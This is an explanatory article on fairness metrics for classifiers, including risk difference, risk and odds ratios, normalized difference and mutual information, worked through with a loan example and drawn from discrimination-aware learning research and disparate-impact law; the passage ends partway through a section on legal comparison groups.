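# Risk difference and other group-fairness metrics as constraints on classifiers

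## What discrimination-aware learning tries to do

Discrimination-aware learning is a branch of machine learning that looks for accurate decision rules that do not disadvantage people because of a trait such as sex or race. Lenders, employers and universities use decision rules to choose which applicants get a loan, a job or a place. A program that sorts applicants in this way is a classifier, and its rule usually comes from a learning algorithm rather than a person. The algorithm takes a file of past cases, each with an applicant's details (income, credit history, employment) and an outcome, and searches for the rule that best reproduces the outcomes from the details. The lender then applies that rule to new applicants.

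Most learning methods assume that the historical data are correct and represent the population well, but Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, observes that this is often far from reality. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give the example of an employment bureau that trains a program on its own files to match candidates with jobs. The bureau counts a match as a success if the company hired the candidate, and companies had systematically favoured white men for senior posts. An accurate model of those files will therefore favour white men for senior posts too, and more consistently than any single recruiter.

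The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the lender Earnest Operations had trained its underwriting models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions and had never tested them for unequal effects on different groups (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

Prejudiced records are only one source of discrimination. Kamiran and Calders also describe a bank that wants to know whether an applicant's family could help if the applicant lost a job. The bank cannot observe this, but suppose it correlates with ethnicity. A model that uses ethnicity as a proxy will then predict defaults better and earn the bank more money, but using ethnicity this way is still illegal. Better data on past repayments would not solve the problem, because the records are already correct.

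### Why deleting the trait is not enough

Removing the protected attribute from the training data does not prevent discrimination when other attributes carry the same information. Researchers call this approach "fairness through unawareness". *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term for the requirement that decisions make no explicit use of protected attributes. The classic example of its failure is redlining, in which banks refused loans to residents of selected neighbourhoods. Race was not formally a criterion, but the excluded neighbourhoods had a much larger non-white population than average.

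Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, work through the case with invented numbers. In their credit file, 25% of New Yorkers have a bad credit rating, compared with 95% of people in the neighbourhood with ZIP code 10451. The file does not record race, but census data show that 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are black. Of every 100 residents, then, 95 have a bad rating and 80 are black. Even if all five residents without a bad rating are black, 75 of the 80 black residents, or 94%, have one. An analyst can therefore establish, without a race column in the file, that black residents of this neighbourhood have bad ratings at no less than 3.7 times the citywide rate. By the same arithmetic, at least 15 of the 20 other residents also have a bad rating. Both groups fare badly within the neighbourhood, and the racial disadvantage appears only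 when one considers the neighbourhood's racial makeup.

Kamiran and Calders measured how much deleting the sensitive trait reduces the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. They trained a decision tree (a classifier built as a sequence of yes-or-no questions) on four real datasets, once with the trait and once without it, and compared the gaps.

| Dataset | What the tree predicts | Gap with the trait (points) | Gap without it (points) |
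|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Good or bad credit | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| Census income | Income above $50,000 | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| Communities and crimes | High or low violent crime in a community | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch 2001 census | High- or low-level occupation | 34.91 | 17.92 |

Deleting the trait column nearly halved the gap in the Dutch data. It did nothing on Census income, where the trait was sex, probably because another column records whether a person is a husband or a wife. Kamiran and Calders also tried deleting the columns that correlate most with the trait. This typically reduced both the gap and the accuracy, since those columns also held information needed for the prediction.

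A newer version of the neighbourhood problem arose in the Massachusetts case, where Earnest's model used the average loan default rate of the institution an applicant had attended. According to the state Attorney General's Office, this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and the settlement requires the company to stop using it.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

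Lawyers distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected trait, while indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. The nearest terms in US law are disparate treatment and disparate impact. In *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis*, Romei and Ruggieri (2013) illustrate the first with a restaurant that refuses to serve Roma people. For the second, they cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a US case in which an employer required a high-school diploma for unskilled work that didn't require literacy, which excluded most black applicants.

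Unequal results amount to indirect discrimination only if they are unjustified. A haulage company that requires a truck-driving licence will turn away more women than men, but Romei and Ruggieri treat the requirement as lawful because the job cannot be done without a licence. In US credit law, the status of indirect discrimination is currently in dispute. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped it from its enforcement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the change.

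Žliobaitė turns the legal pair into two conditions on a classifier. The first is that people who are alike in everything except the protected trait should receive the same prediction. Žliobaitė calls this the twin test, in which a brother and sister with identical applications should get identical answers. If X is a person's other characteristics, S the protected trait and Ŷ the decision, the condition is E(Ŷ | X, S) = E(Ŷ | X), so once X is known, knowing S does not change the expected decision. The second condition is that predictions may differ across groups only as far as the other characteristics justify. A classifier that never receives S as an input automatically passes the twin test. The redlining bank also passes it, since it turns down white and black residents of the same street alike, but it fails the second condition.

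Žliobaitė says the hard part is working out how much difference the other characteristics justify. No formula can settle this, so someone has to choose which characteristics are legitimate grounds for a decision. Much of the disagreement about fairness metrics comes from that choice.

### Finding discrimination and preventing it

Discrimination-aware learning aims to determine whether, and where, a group fared worse in a set of recorded decisions (discrimination discovery), and to build classifiers that avoid this in future decisions (discrimination prevention).

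Discovering discrimination takes more than comparing two averages. A bank's overall figures may show no difference between men and women while older women find it extremely difficult to get a car loan. Ruggieri and colleagues point out that any combination of age, purpose, district and so on could define a group that faces discrimination, and that an analyst who checks only the suspicious combinations will miss the rest. They use a program to extract rules of the form "people of this description get a bad rating" from the data, and to flag each rule in which adding a protected trait to the description multiplies the rate of bad ratings by more than a chosen threshold. A more traditional method fits a regression model that includes the protected trait and checks whether the trait's coefficient differs significantly from zero.

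Work on discovering discrimination came first. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) introduced discriminatory classification rules and showed that removing the discriminatory attributes is not enough when someone has background knowledge, such as the census figures in the ZIP code example. They tested the approach on the German credit data, a set of 1,000 bank customers with good or bad credit. In their follow-up, *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009), they defined measures of discrimination based on the table of who got which decision and proposed a way to correct the discriminatory rules in a rule-based classifier.

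Work on prevention followed almost at once. In 2009 Kamiran and Calders published *Classifying without discriminating*, which presented a scheme for learning unbiased models from biased training data. *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, presented at a workshop in Miami that December, defined the task as finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued trait. In 2010 Calders and Sicco Verwer adapted naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, for the same purpose. Their paper won a Test of Time Award ten years later, according to TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020).

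An analyst looking for discrimination needs a numerical measure to judge whether a gap exists, and an engineer trying to prevent discrimination needs one that the algorithm can keep low.

### The running example

The same example applies to all the metrics that follow. A lender receives 1,000 applications, 400 from the protected group (the group that may be at a disadvantage) and 600 from the comparison group. The lender approves 120 applicants from the protected group and 300 from the comparison group.

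| | Approved (Ŷ = 1) | Denied (Ŷ = 0) | Total | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group (S = 1) | a = 120 | b = 280 | n₁ = 400 | p₁ = 30% |
| Comparison group (S = 0) | c = 300 | d = 300 | n₀ = 600 | p₀ = 50% |
| All applicants | 420 | 580 | 1,000 | 42% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the benefit, here a loan. The risk difference is the difference between the two groups' selection rates, here 20 percentage points. Ŷ is the decision, whether made by a loan officer or a classifier, and Y is the true outcome, whether the applicant would repay. The table does not include Y, which a real lender learns only for the people it lends to. It also does not include X, the applicants' incomes and credit histories, so nobody can tell from these counts alone whether the 20-point difference is justified.

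Pedreschi and colleagues, and later Ruggieri and colleagues, count the bad outcome, such as a denial of credit, whereas the rates here count approvals. In the example, the denial rates are 70% and 50%. Switching from approvals to denials changes only the sign of the difference between two rates, but it changes the value of their ratio.

### Three places to intervene

An engineer can try to shrink the gap by changing the training data, the training procedure or the finished model. Žliobaitė sorted the early methods this way, and recent reviews such as *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) still do, under the names pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

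Kamiran and Calders's "massaging" is a method of the first sort. If the table above shows the lender's past decisions, which will serve as training data, the method first trains a preliminary model to score all the applicants. It then relabels the highest-scoring denied applicants in the protected group as approved, and the same number of the lowest-scoring approved applicants in the comparison group as denied. The number of swaps needed to close the gap is the gap times the sizes of the two groups, divided by the total number of applicants: 0.20 × 400 × 600 / 1,000 = 48. After 48 swaps, 168 of the 400 protected applicants and 252 of the 600 comparison applicants are labeled as approved, which is 42% of each group, and total approvals stay at 420. Any ordinary algorithm can then learn from the altered data.

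Reweighing, a gentler variant, leaves the labels unchanged and gives some records more weight in training. Each record's weight is the share of the data that its combination of group and decision would have if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Approved members of the protected group make up 12% of the example, but the expected share is 0.40 × 0.42 = 16.8%, so each gets a weight of 16.8 / 12 = 1.4.

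These repairs work fairly well. On the Census income data, a related resampling method cut a decision tree's gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Clean training data make a classifier's decisions likely to be more even, but do not guarantee it.

Changing the finished model gives more direct control. The engineer can change the prediction at some of a decision tree's leaves, or set a separate cut-off score for each group, lowering one until 168 protected applicants pass and raising the other until 252 comparison applicants do. Neither method requires retraining, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) identifies as the main advantage of post-processing. But with separate cut-offs, the lender must know each applicant's group when deciding, and group alone determines whether an applicant whose score lies between the two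 cut-offs gets a loan. This fails the twin test, and Kamiran and Calders rule out such classifiers for their own purposes.

Fairness constraints apply during training. The algorithm still searches for an accurate rule, but it either considers only rules that keep a chosen metric within a limit or penalizes rules that exceed it. The algorithm needs the protected trait in the training data to check the limit. The finished classifier does not need the trait, and Žliobaitė defends using it to learn the rule but not to apply it. An algorithm without access to the trait can produce an even-handed classifier only by chance.

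According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, training-stage methods typically achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because the algorithm optimizes for both at once. In the loan example, a lender might set the tolerance τ at a risk difference of 5 percentage points. If the comparison group's selection rate stayed at 50%, the classifier would have to approve at least 180 of the 400 protected applicants, compared with the 120 the lender had approved.

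## Risk difference and the other measures of unequal selection rates

Researchers have about ten formulas for combining the lender's two selection rates, 30% for the protected group and 50% for the comparison group, into one measure of inequality. All of them measure the size of the gap but not whether it is justified.

### Risk difference and its margin of error

Risk difference is the comparison group's selection rate minus the protected group's:

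RD = p₀ − p₁ = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

The risk difference equals 0 when the two groups' approval rates match, 1 when the lender approves everyone in the comparison group and nobody in the other, and −1 in the reverse case.

This was the most popular measure in early work on discrimination-aware learning, according to Žliobaitė, who calls it mean difference. A later survey, *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), calls it statistical parity difference. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) subtracts in the opposite order, which would give this lender −0.20. The Fairlearn software library, as described in its *Common fairness metrics*, subtracts the lowest selection rate from the highest. The result is never negative, so it does not show which group is worse off, but it works for any number of groups. After talking with legal experts, Žliobaitė also recommends reporting the largest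 gap when there are several groups.

A gap among 1,000 applicants is only an estimate of the gap that the lender's rule would produce among applicants in general. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically strays:

σ = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ) = √( 0.30 × 0.70/400 + 0.50 × 0.50/600 ) ≈ 0.031

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, or from about 0.14 to 0.26 here. The gap is 6.5 standard errors from zero, so chance is an implausible explanation. With only 50 applicants and the same rates (6 approvals out of 20 and 15 out of 30), the interval would run from −0.07 to 0.47, and the lender could not rule out equal approval rates.

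Žliobaitė warns against reading too much into such tests, because a sample may be too small to reveal discrimination, and a very large sample can make a trivial gap statistically significant. With a million applicants in the same proportions, selection rates of 50% and 49.5% would differ by almost five standard errors.

### Ratios of denials, approvals and odds

Dividing the rates instead of subtracting them gives two more measures. The risk ratio is the ratio of the denial rates, 0.70/0.50 = 1.4, so the lender turned down protected applicants 1.4 times as often as the others. The impact ratio is the ratio of the approval rates, 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, so protected applicants got loans 40% less often.

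The odds ratio compares the two groups' odds of denial, meaning the number of denials per approval. These odds are 280/120 = 2.33 in the protected group and 300/300 = 1 in the comparison group, so the odds ratio is 2.33. The odds ratio always equals the risk ratio divided by the impact ratio, so it is close to the risk ratio when denials are rare and the impact ratio is therefore near 1. In the loan example, denials are common, and the protected group is denied 1.4 times as often as the comparison group, not 2.33 times. The odds ratio is popular partly because the coefficients of logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, convert directly into odds ratios.

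The impact ratio has several names, which can cause confusion. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012), in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, call it "relative chance" or "selection rate", and *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* calls it "disparate impact". How to read the ratio also depends on whether the classifier predicts a good or bad outcome. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), the two lending models predict default, so a positive prediction hurts the applicant and a ratio above 1 is adverse.

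Pedreschi and colleagues define three more measures, the extended difference, the extended ratio and the extended chance, which compare the protected group with all applicants rather than with the comparison group. These measures use the overall selection rate p, which is 0.42 here.

| Measure | Formula | Loan example | Value at equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₀ − p₁ | 0.20 | 0 |
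| Risk ratio | (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) | 1.40 | 1 |
| Impact ratio | p₁/p₀ | 0.60 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | [(1 − p₁)/p₁] ÷ [(1 − p₀)/p₀] | 2.33 | 1 |
| Extended difference | p − p₁ | 0.12 | 0 |
| Extended ratio | (1 − p₁)/(1 − p) | 1.21 | 1 |
| Extended chance | p₁/p | 0.71 | 1 |
| Normalized difference | (p₀ − p₁)/d_max | 0.29 | 0 |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.5 + 0.5(p₀ − p₁) | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information, scaled to 0–1 | see below | 0.03 | 0 |

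The overall rate includes the protected group, so the extended measures are closer to equality. The extended difference is the risk difference times the comparison group's share of applicants, here 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12. If the protected group made up 90% of applicants, the same selection rates of 30% and 50% would give an extended difference of only 0.02.

### Normalized difference, AUC and mutual information

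A lender that approves almost everyone cannot have a large risk difference, and neither can one that approves almost no one. Normalized difference allows for this by dividing the risk difference by d_max, the largest value it could take at the same overall selection rate. To find that value, imagine a queue in which every member of the comparison group stands ahead of every member of the protected group. The lender has 420 loans to give and the comparison group has 600 members, so all 420 would go to that group. The selection rates would be 70% and 0%, which makes d_max 0.70 and the normalized difference 0.20/0.70 = 0.29. With 700 loans, the whole comparison group would be served and 100 would be left for the 400 protected applicants, a gap of 100% − 25% = 75 points. The general formula covers both cases:

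d_max = min( p/(n₀/n), (1 − p)/(n₁/n) )

Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, proposed the measure after an experiment on the Census income data. A logistic regression estimated each person's chance of a high income, and Žliobaitė moved the cut-off for a positive prediction from 0 to 1. The gap between men's and women's positive prediction rates shrank towards zero as the cut-off neared either 0 or 1, although the model's ranking of people did not change.

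Risk difference can make a classifier look fairer than it is, because selecting fewer people can lower the largest possible gap between groups. In the test data, 24.7% of people had high incomes, and the gap between men and women was 19.9 points. A model trained without the sex column predicted high incomes for only 20.1% of people, with a gap of 17.6 points. The largest possible gap fell proportionally more, from about 37 points to about 30, so the normalized difference, which divides the gap by its largest possible value, rose from 0.54 to 0.60.

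AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the comparison group gets a better result than a randomly chosen member of the protected group, with ties counting half. For the lender, the comparison applicant gets the better result with probability 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35, and the two tie with probability 0.50, so the AUC is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. For yes-or-no decisions, the AUC equals one half plus half the risk difference, so it adds no information beyond it. It is useful when the outcome is a number, such as an interest rate.

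Mutual information measures how much knowing a person's group reduces uncertainty about the decision. In the loan example it is 0.029 bits. Dividing by √(H(Ŷ)H(S)), where H is the uncertainty (entropy) in the decisions and group labels, gives a scaled value of 0.03. The measure handles more than two groups easily, but it has no sign, so it would still be 0.03 if the two groups' labels were swapped.

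### The same direction but a different size

All these measures except mutual information and Fairlearn's unsigned versions identify the same group as worse off. If the protected group has the lower selection rate, it also has the higher denial rate and the higher odds of denial. The overall rate lies between the two groups' rates, so comparing a group with the overall rate doesn't change which group is worse off. Pedreschi and colleagues state that the risk difference is at least 0 exactly when the risk ratio and odds ratio are at least 1 and the impact ratio is at most 1, and that the same holds for the extended versions.

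The size of the disadvantage is another matter. Consider three lenders, each with a risk difference of one percentage point and the same 600 and 400 applicants as before:

| Selection rates (comparison, protected) | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Impact ratio | Odds ratio | Normalized difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, 98% | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.99 | 2.02 | 0.29 |
| 50%, 49% | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0.01 |
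| 2%, 1% | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 2.02 | 0.38 |

The risk difference is one percentage point for all three lenders. The lender in the top row refuses protected applicants twice as often as other applicants, although both groups have almost the same chance of getting a loan. Only the risk ratio shows a large disparity there. The lender in the bottom row approves protected applicants half as often as others, although it refuses almost everyone in both groups, and only the impact ratio shows a large disparity. For the lender in the middle row, the gap is negligible by every measure.

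### What an analyst would miss

The disagreement matters to an analyst who must pick a few suspicious cases out of thousands. Pedreschi and colleagues studied this by extracting rules from the 1,000 records of the German credit data, each combining a protected group, a context and a bad credit rating. One such rule was about foreign workers who want to buy a new car. The protected groups were women who were not single, foreign workers and older people, and each rule had to match at least 20 people (2% of the records). They then ranked the rules by each measure and compared the top 1,000 from each ranking.

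| List ranked by | Measure used to check it | 1,000th-highest rule on that measure | Most extreme rule absent from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | Risk ratio | 2.10 | 2.48 |
| Risk difference | Risk ratio | 2.10 | 6.26 |
| Impact ratio | Risk ratio | 2.10 | 7.77 |
| Extended ratio | Risk ratio | 2.10 | 9.52 |
| Risk ratio | Risk difference | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Extended difference | Risk difference | 0.20 | 0.59 |

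An analyst who ranked by risk difference would therefore miss a context in which members of the protected group got bad ratings 6.26 times as often as others. The gap in that context was too small for the top 1,000, so it was at most 0.199. This means under 4% of the comparison group had a bad rating, against under 24% of the protected group, which makes it a real-data example of the rare-outcome case in the previous table. An analyst who ranked by risk ratio would instead miss a context with a gap of 0.36.

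Replacing the comparison group with the overall average distorted the rankings even more. The list ranked by extended ratio omitted the most extreme rule by risk ratio, and the list ranked by extended difference omitted the most extreme rule by risk difference. That second rule had a gap of 0.59, so it could miss the list only if the comparison group made up at most 13% of the people in that context, which would make the "average" mostly the protected group itself.

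Risk ratio and odds ratio produced similar lists, as did risk difference and impact ratio. Risk ratio and impact ratio produced the least similar lists. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that this difference matters legally, because they associate the risk ratio with the EU Court of Justice and the impact ratio with US law. Their concluding section reverses these associations. The version in the body of the paper is correct, since the American four-fifths rule compares selection rates.

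The exact figures come from one small dataset and depend on the minimum context size. When Pedreschi and colleagues admitted rules that matched as little as 0.5% of the records, even the lists for extended difference and extended chance, which had been almost identical, diverged. An analyst had to read at least 500 rules from each list before half of them appeared in both.

### A test that normalized difference could not fail

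Žliobaitė's survey recommends normalized difference, or plain risk difference when the groups and the outcomes are well balanced, and advises against ratios. Its evidence is an experiment on artificial data, in which the author knew how much discrimination each dataset contained.

Each file had 10,000 people with random scores and random group labels, so it began with no discrimination. To add 50% discrimination, the program picked half the people at random and rearranged their group labels so that the comparison group held the highest scores among them. The highest scorers in the whole file then received a positive decision, up to a chosen selection rate. Žliobaitė varied the selection rate, the group sizes and the level of discrimination, and averaged 100 runs for each setting.

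Normalized difference recovered the true level of discrimination almost perfectly. Risk difference followed the trend but depended heavily on the group sizes and the selection rate. When 90% of people belonged to the protected group and 90% received a positive decision, even nearly total discrimination gave a risk difference close to zero. Mutual information understated medium levels and could not distinguish discrimination from reverse discrimination. The impact ratio and the odds ratio were very sensitive to imbalance, and at low selection rates they indicated strong discrimination where the program had added almost none.

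But normalized difference was bound to perform best because of how the program adds discrimination. Suppose it adds 50% discrimination to the loan example. In the rearranged half, the 300 comparison applicants get all 210 loans and the 200 protected applicants get none, which produces the largest possible gap (d_max), 70 points. In the other half, both groups have a selection rate of 42%. Over the whole file, the rates are 56% and 21%, a gap of 35 points, and dividing by 70 gives the original 50%. In general, a discrimination level of D produces a gap of D × d_max, apart from random variation, so dividing by d_max recovers D.

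So the experiment shows how far each measure departs from one definition of discrimination, which readers may or may not accept. The definition is harder to accept at extreme settings. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people belong to the protected group, and there are 900 positive decisions. Total discrimination then means selecting 100% of the unprotected group and 89% of the protected group. The program counts this as the worst possible treatment, though a protected applicant with an 89% chance of a loan might not consider it so.

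Now suppose there are only 100 positive decisions and the program adds 10% discrimination. The selection rates are then 19% and 9%. Members of the comparison group are more than twice as likely to get a loan, which counts against Žliobaitė's complaint that ratios exaggerate discrimination when few decisions are positive.

Normalized difference is also closer to the ratios than the advice implies. When there are fewer loans than members of the comparison group, as in the running example, it simplifies to 1 − p₁/p, which is one minus the extended chance (1 − 0.71 = 0.29). When loans outnumber the comparison group, it simplifies to 1 − (1 − p₀)/(1 − p), which is one minus a ratio of denial rates. In both cases, normalized difference is one minus the ratio of a group's rate to the overall rate, so 0 means equality and 1 means the worst case.

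Žliobaitė's other objection to ratios is that they are asymmetric. If the two groups traded places, the lender's risk difference would go from 0.20 to −0.20, while its impact ratio would go from 0.60 to 1.67. The ratio lies between 0 and 1 when a group is disadvantaged, but can take any value above 1 when the disadvantage is reversed. This makes ratios awkward to average or plot, but taking logarithms removes the asymmetry. The logarithms of 0.60 and 1.67 are −0.51 and 0.51, and *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) lists the log odds ratio as a separate measure.

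A different model of how groups come to differ also undoes the stability that made normalized difference attractive. Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, imagines two groups whose test scores follow bell curves, one lying somewhat below the other. At a high cut-off, 20% of the advantaged group and 37% of the disadvantaged group fail. The examiner then lowers the cut-off, and the failure rates drop to 5% and about 13%. Nobody's score has changed. Treating the disadvantaged group as the protected group, and assuming groups of equal size, the measures move as follows:

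| Cut-off | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Impact ratio | Odds ratio | Normalized difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.17 | 1.85 | 0.79 | 2.35 | 0.30 |
| Low | 0.08 | 2.60 | 0.92 | 2.84 | 0.44 |

Risk difference and impact ratio improve, while the other three get worse. Scanlan prefers to estimate the distance between the two bell curves, which stays at about half a standard deviation. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the scores follow bell curves. It also measures how the groups differ before anyone makes a decision, which is not quite what a lender's regulator wants to know.

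### The case for ratios

Ratios have gained defenders since Žliobaitė's survey, mainly because a small difference in risk can be a large relative difference when an outcome is rare. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026), a paper about limits on what any learning system can achieve, lists reasons for using ratios. Its "risk ratio" can compare any two groups' average costs or rates, including selection rates. Risks of 2% and 1% differ by as much as risks of 51% and 50%, but in the first pair one group's risk is twice the other's.

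Than also argues that a general improvement can hide a growing inequality. Suppose a lender wrongly rejects 40% of creditworthy applicants in the protected group and 20% in the comparison group. A better model cuts these rates to 10% and 4%. The difference between the rates falls from 20 percentage points to 6, but the ratio of the protected group's rate to the comparison group's rises from 2 to 2.5.

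A disparity in a real model can have a small gap but a large ratio, or the reverse. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) asked eight vision-language models questions about hiring, policing and healthcare, based on 1,505 photographs of faces. They counted some answers as adverse, for example that the person looked sick. InternVL3 gave adverse healthcare answers for 0.9% of questions about Black people and 0.1% of those about Asian people, a gap of 0.8 points but a ratio of 9. Llama-3.2-Vision gave them for 58.0% of questions about men and 46.2% of those about women, a gap almost 15 times as large but a ratio of only 1.3.

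The most systematic comparison is by Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*. They asked the authors of five recent papers why they had trained their models with a difference rather than a ratio, and all five had simply followed earlier work. Yeh and colleagues define the ratio gap as one minus the smaller rate divided by the larger, so that 0 means equality, as it does for a difference. For the lender's selection rates, the ratio gap is 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.40. It always equals the difference divided by the larger rate:

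ratio gap = difference / larger rate = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40

No selection rate exceeds 1, so the ratio gap is always at least as large as the difference. A lender that keeps the ratio gap below 0.05 therefore also keeps the difference below 5 percentage points. But a difference below 5 points can occur with any ratio gap up to 1, which is the gap when the lender approves no one from one group.

How much the choice of measure matters depends on where the selection rates lie. The ratio gap is the difference divided by the higher rate, so if both rates lie between a and b, a difference of D implies a ratio gap between D/b and D/(a + D). For rates between 40% and 70%, a difference of 5 points implies a ratio gap between 0.07 and 0.11, so the choice hardly matters. For rates between 1% and 41%, the same difference implies a ratio gap anywhere from 0.12 to 0.83.

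Yeh and colleagues then tested how the difference and the ratio behave in actual models. They drew 1.5 million logistic regressions at random and applied them to COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and to LIAR, a collection of political statements for testing lie detection. Overall accuracy mostly stayed between 30% and 70%, and its difference and ratio moved almost together. False positive and false negative rates ranged from 0 to 1, and the same difference in these rates could correspond to many different ratios.

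When the protected trait and its proxies were removed from the inputs, the risk differences shrank without any constraint, but the ratio gaps still ranged from 0 to 1. An ordinary model may therefore already satisfy a limit on the risk difference.

When Yeh and colleagues added either the difference or the ratio gap to the training objective as a penalty, the resulting models fell along nearly the same line. The choice mattered more with a Seldonian algorithm, which guarantees with high confidence that a model meets its constraint. On COMPAS, models trained to have similar false-negative differences had widely varying ratios. Yeh and colleagues recommend using ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences, and reporting both.

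Their mathematics applies to selection rates as it does to any other rate, but the claim that ratios are stricter rests on comparing a ratio gap of 0.05 with a difference of 0.05. A lender could instead choose a looser ratio limit or a tighter difference limit. The stronger point is that no fixed limit on the difference, however tight, controls the ratio when rates can approach zero.

### Which outcome to count

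Unlike the size of a difference, a ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts approvals or denials. Approval rates of 98% and 99% give a ratio gap of 0.01, but the denial rates for the same applicants give 0.50. Medical statisticians have argued about this since at least 1958, when Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, published *Shall we count the living or the dead?* Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, attributes part of the lasting disagreement over relative risks to their dependence on the outcome counted. The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting the opposite outcome only inverts it, so that an odds ratio of 2.33 becomes 0.43, but few people can interpret odds intuitively.

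In health surveys, the ratio between two groups' rates can depend heavily on whether one counts the people who receive care or those who go without it. In *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007) compared rich and poor people in 43 low- and middle-income countries. In Brazil, poor women were over 20 times as likely as rich women to give birth without a skilled attendant. But most births had an attendant, and rich women were only 1.38 times as likely as poor women to have one. The countries' rankings by the two ratios had a correlation of −0.47, so countries that looked relatively equal by one ratio tended to look unequal by the other.

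Houweling and colleagues also found that both kinds of measure depend on the overall rate. If 90% of children get a vaccine and half the population is poor, the gap between rich and poor cannot exceed 20 points and the ratio cannot exceed 1.25. The 20-point ceiling is the d_max used in normalized difference. They reject Scanlan's view that relative inequality in deaths almost inevitably rises as deaths become rarer. Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan, for example, had comparatively low child mortality, but their ratios between poor and rich were only 1.15 and 1.01.

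When outcomes are rare, a ratio can also depend on a handful of cases. The ninefold disparity in Khazaie and colleagues' results comes from 171 photographs of Asian people and six healthcare questions with an adverse answer, or 1,026 answers. A rate of 0.1% is about one of those answers. A second adverse answer would have cut the ratio from 9 to between 4 and 5, but changed the difference by only 0.1 percentage points. They give no confidence intervals, so the figure of 9 is a reason to collect more data rather than an estimate of how biased the model is.

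*Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* reports the same sensitivity to small denominators in data from 92 countries. Than acknowledges this problem and sets a minimum value for the denominator. With a minimum of 1%, risks of 0.02% and 0.01% no longer give a ratio of 2, because the calculation divides 0.02% by 1% instead of 0.01%.

Reporting both the difference and the ratio is an easy precaution. When both groups' rates rise or fall together, the two measures can move in opposite directions (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015, *Measuring health disparities*), so a researcher who reports only one can make a trend look better or worse. Reporting guidelines in epidemiology already call for both, according to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*. Publishing each group's selection rate and size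 is even better, because readers can then calculate every measure in the table of formulas.

An engineer who trains a classifier under a constraint usually has to pick one measure, and the expected selection rate is the best guide to which one. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a common research convention of treating a risk difference below 0.1 as broadly acceptable. A lender with few loans to give could meet that standard while approving 9% of the comparison group and nobody from the protected group. A limit on the impact ratio would prevent this.

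The impact ratio is the wrong safeguard for a lender that approves nearly everyone. If the lender approves 99% of other applicants and 90% of protected applicants, the impact ratio is 0.91 and the risk difference is 0.09, even though protected applicants are denied ten times as often. The engineer should instead limit the ratio of denial rates, if the data contain enough denials to estimate it. When selection rates are in the middle of the range, as in the running example, risk difference is adequate and easier to explain.

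## Which measure and which threshold the law uses

A court does not treat a gap in selection rates as proof of indirect discrimination. It treats a large enough gap as preliminary evidence, known as a prima facie case, which the defendant may then rebut. In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment, lays down the sequence. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out three steps:

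1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The haulage company that requires a truck-driving licence would lose at the first step and win at the second. Fairness metrics matter mostly at the first step, where a court must decide whom to compare, which measure to use and how large a gap is enough.

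### Whom to compare

The lender in the running example gave 120 of its 420 loans to the protected group, which made up 40% of applicants. A proportional share would have been 168 loans, so the shortfall is 48. If the protected group makes up 60% of the town, a share proportional to the town's population would have been 252 loans, and the shortfall is 132.

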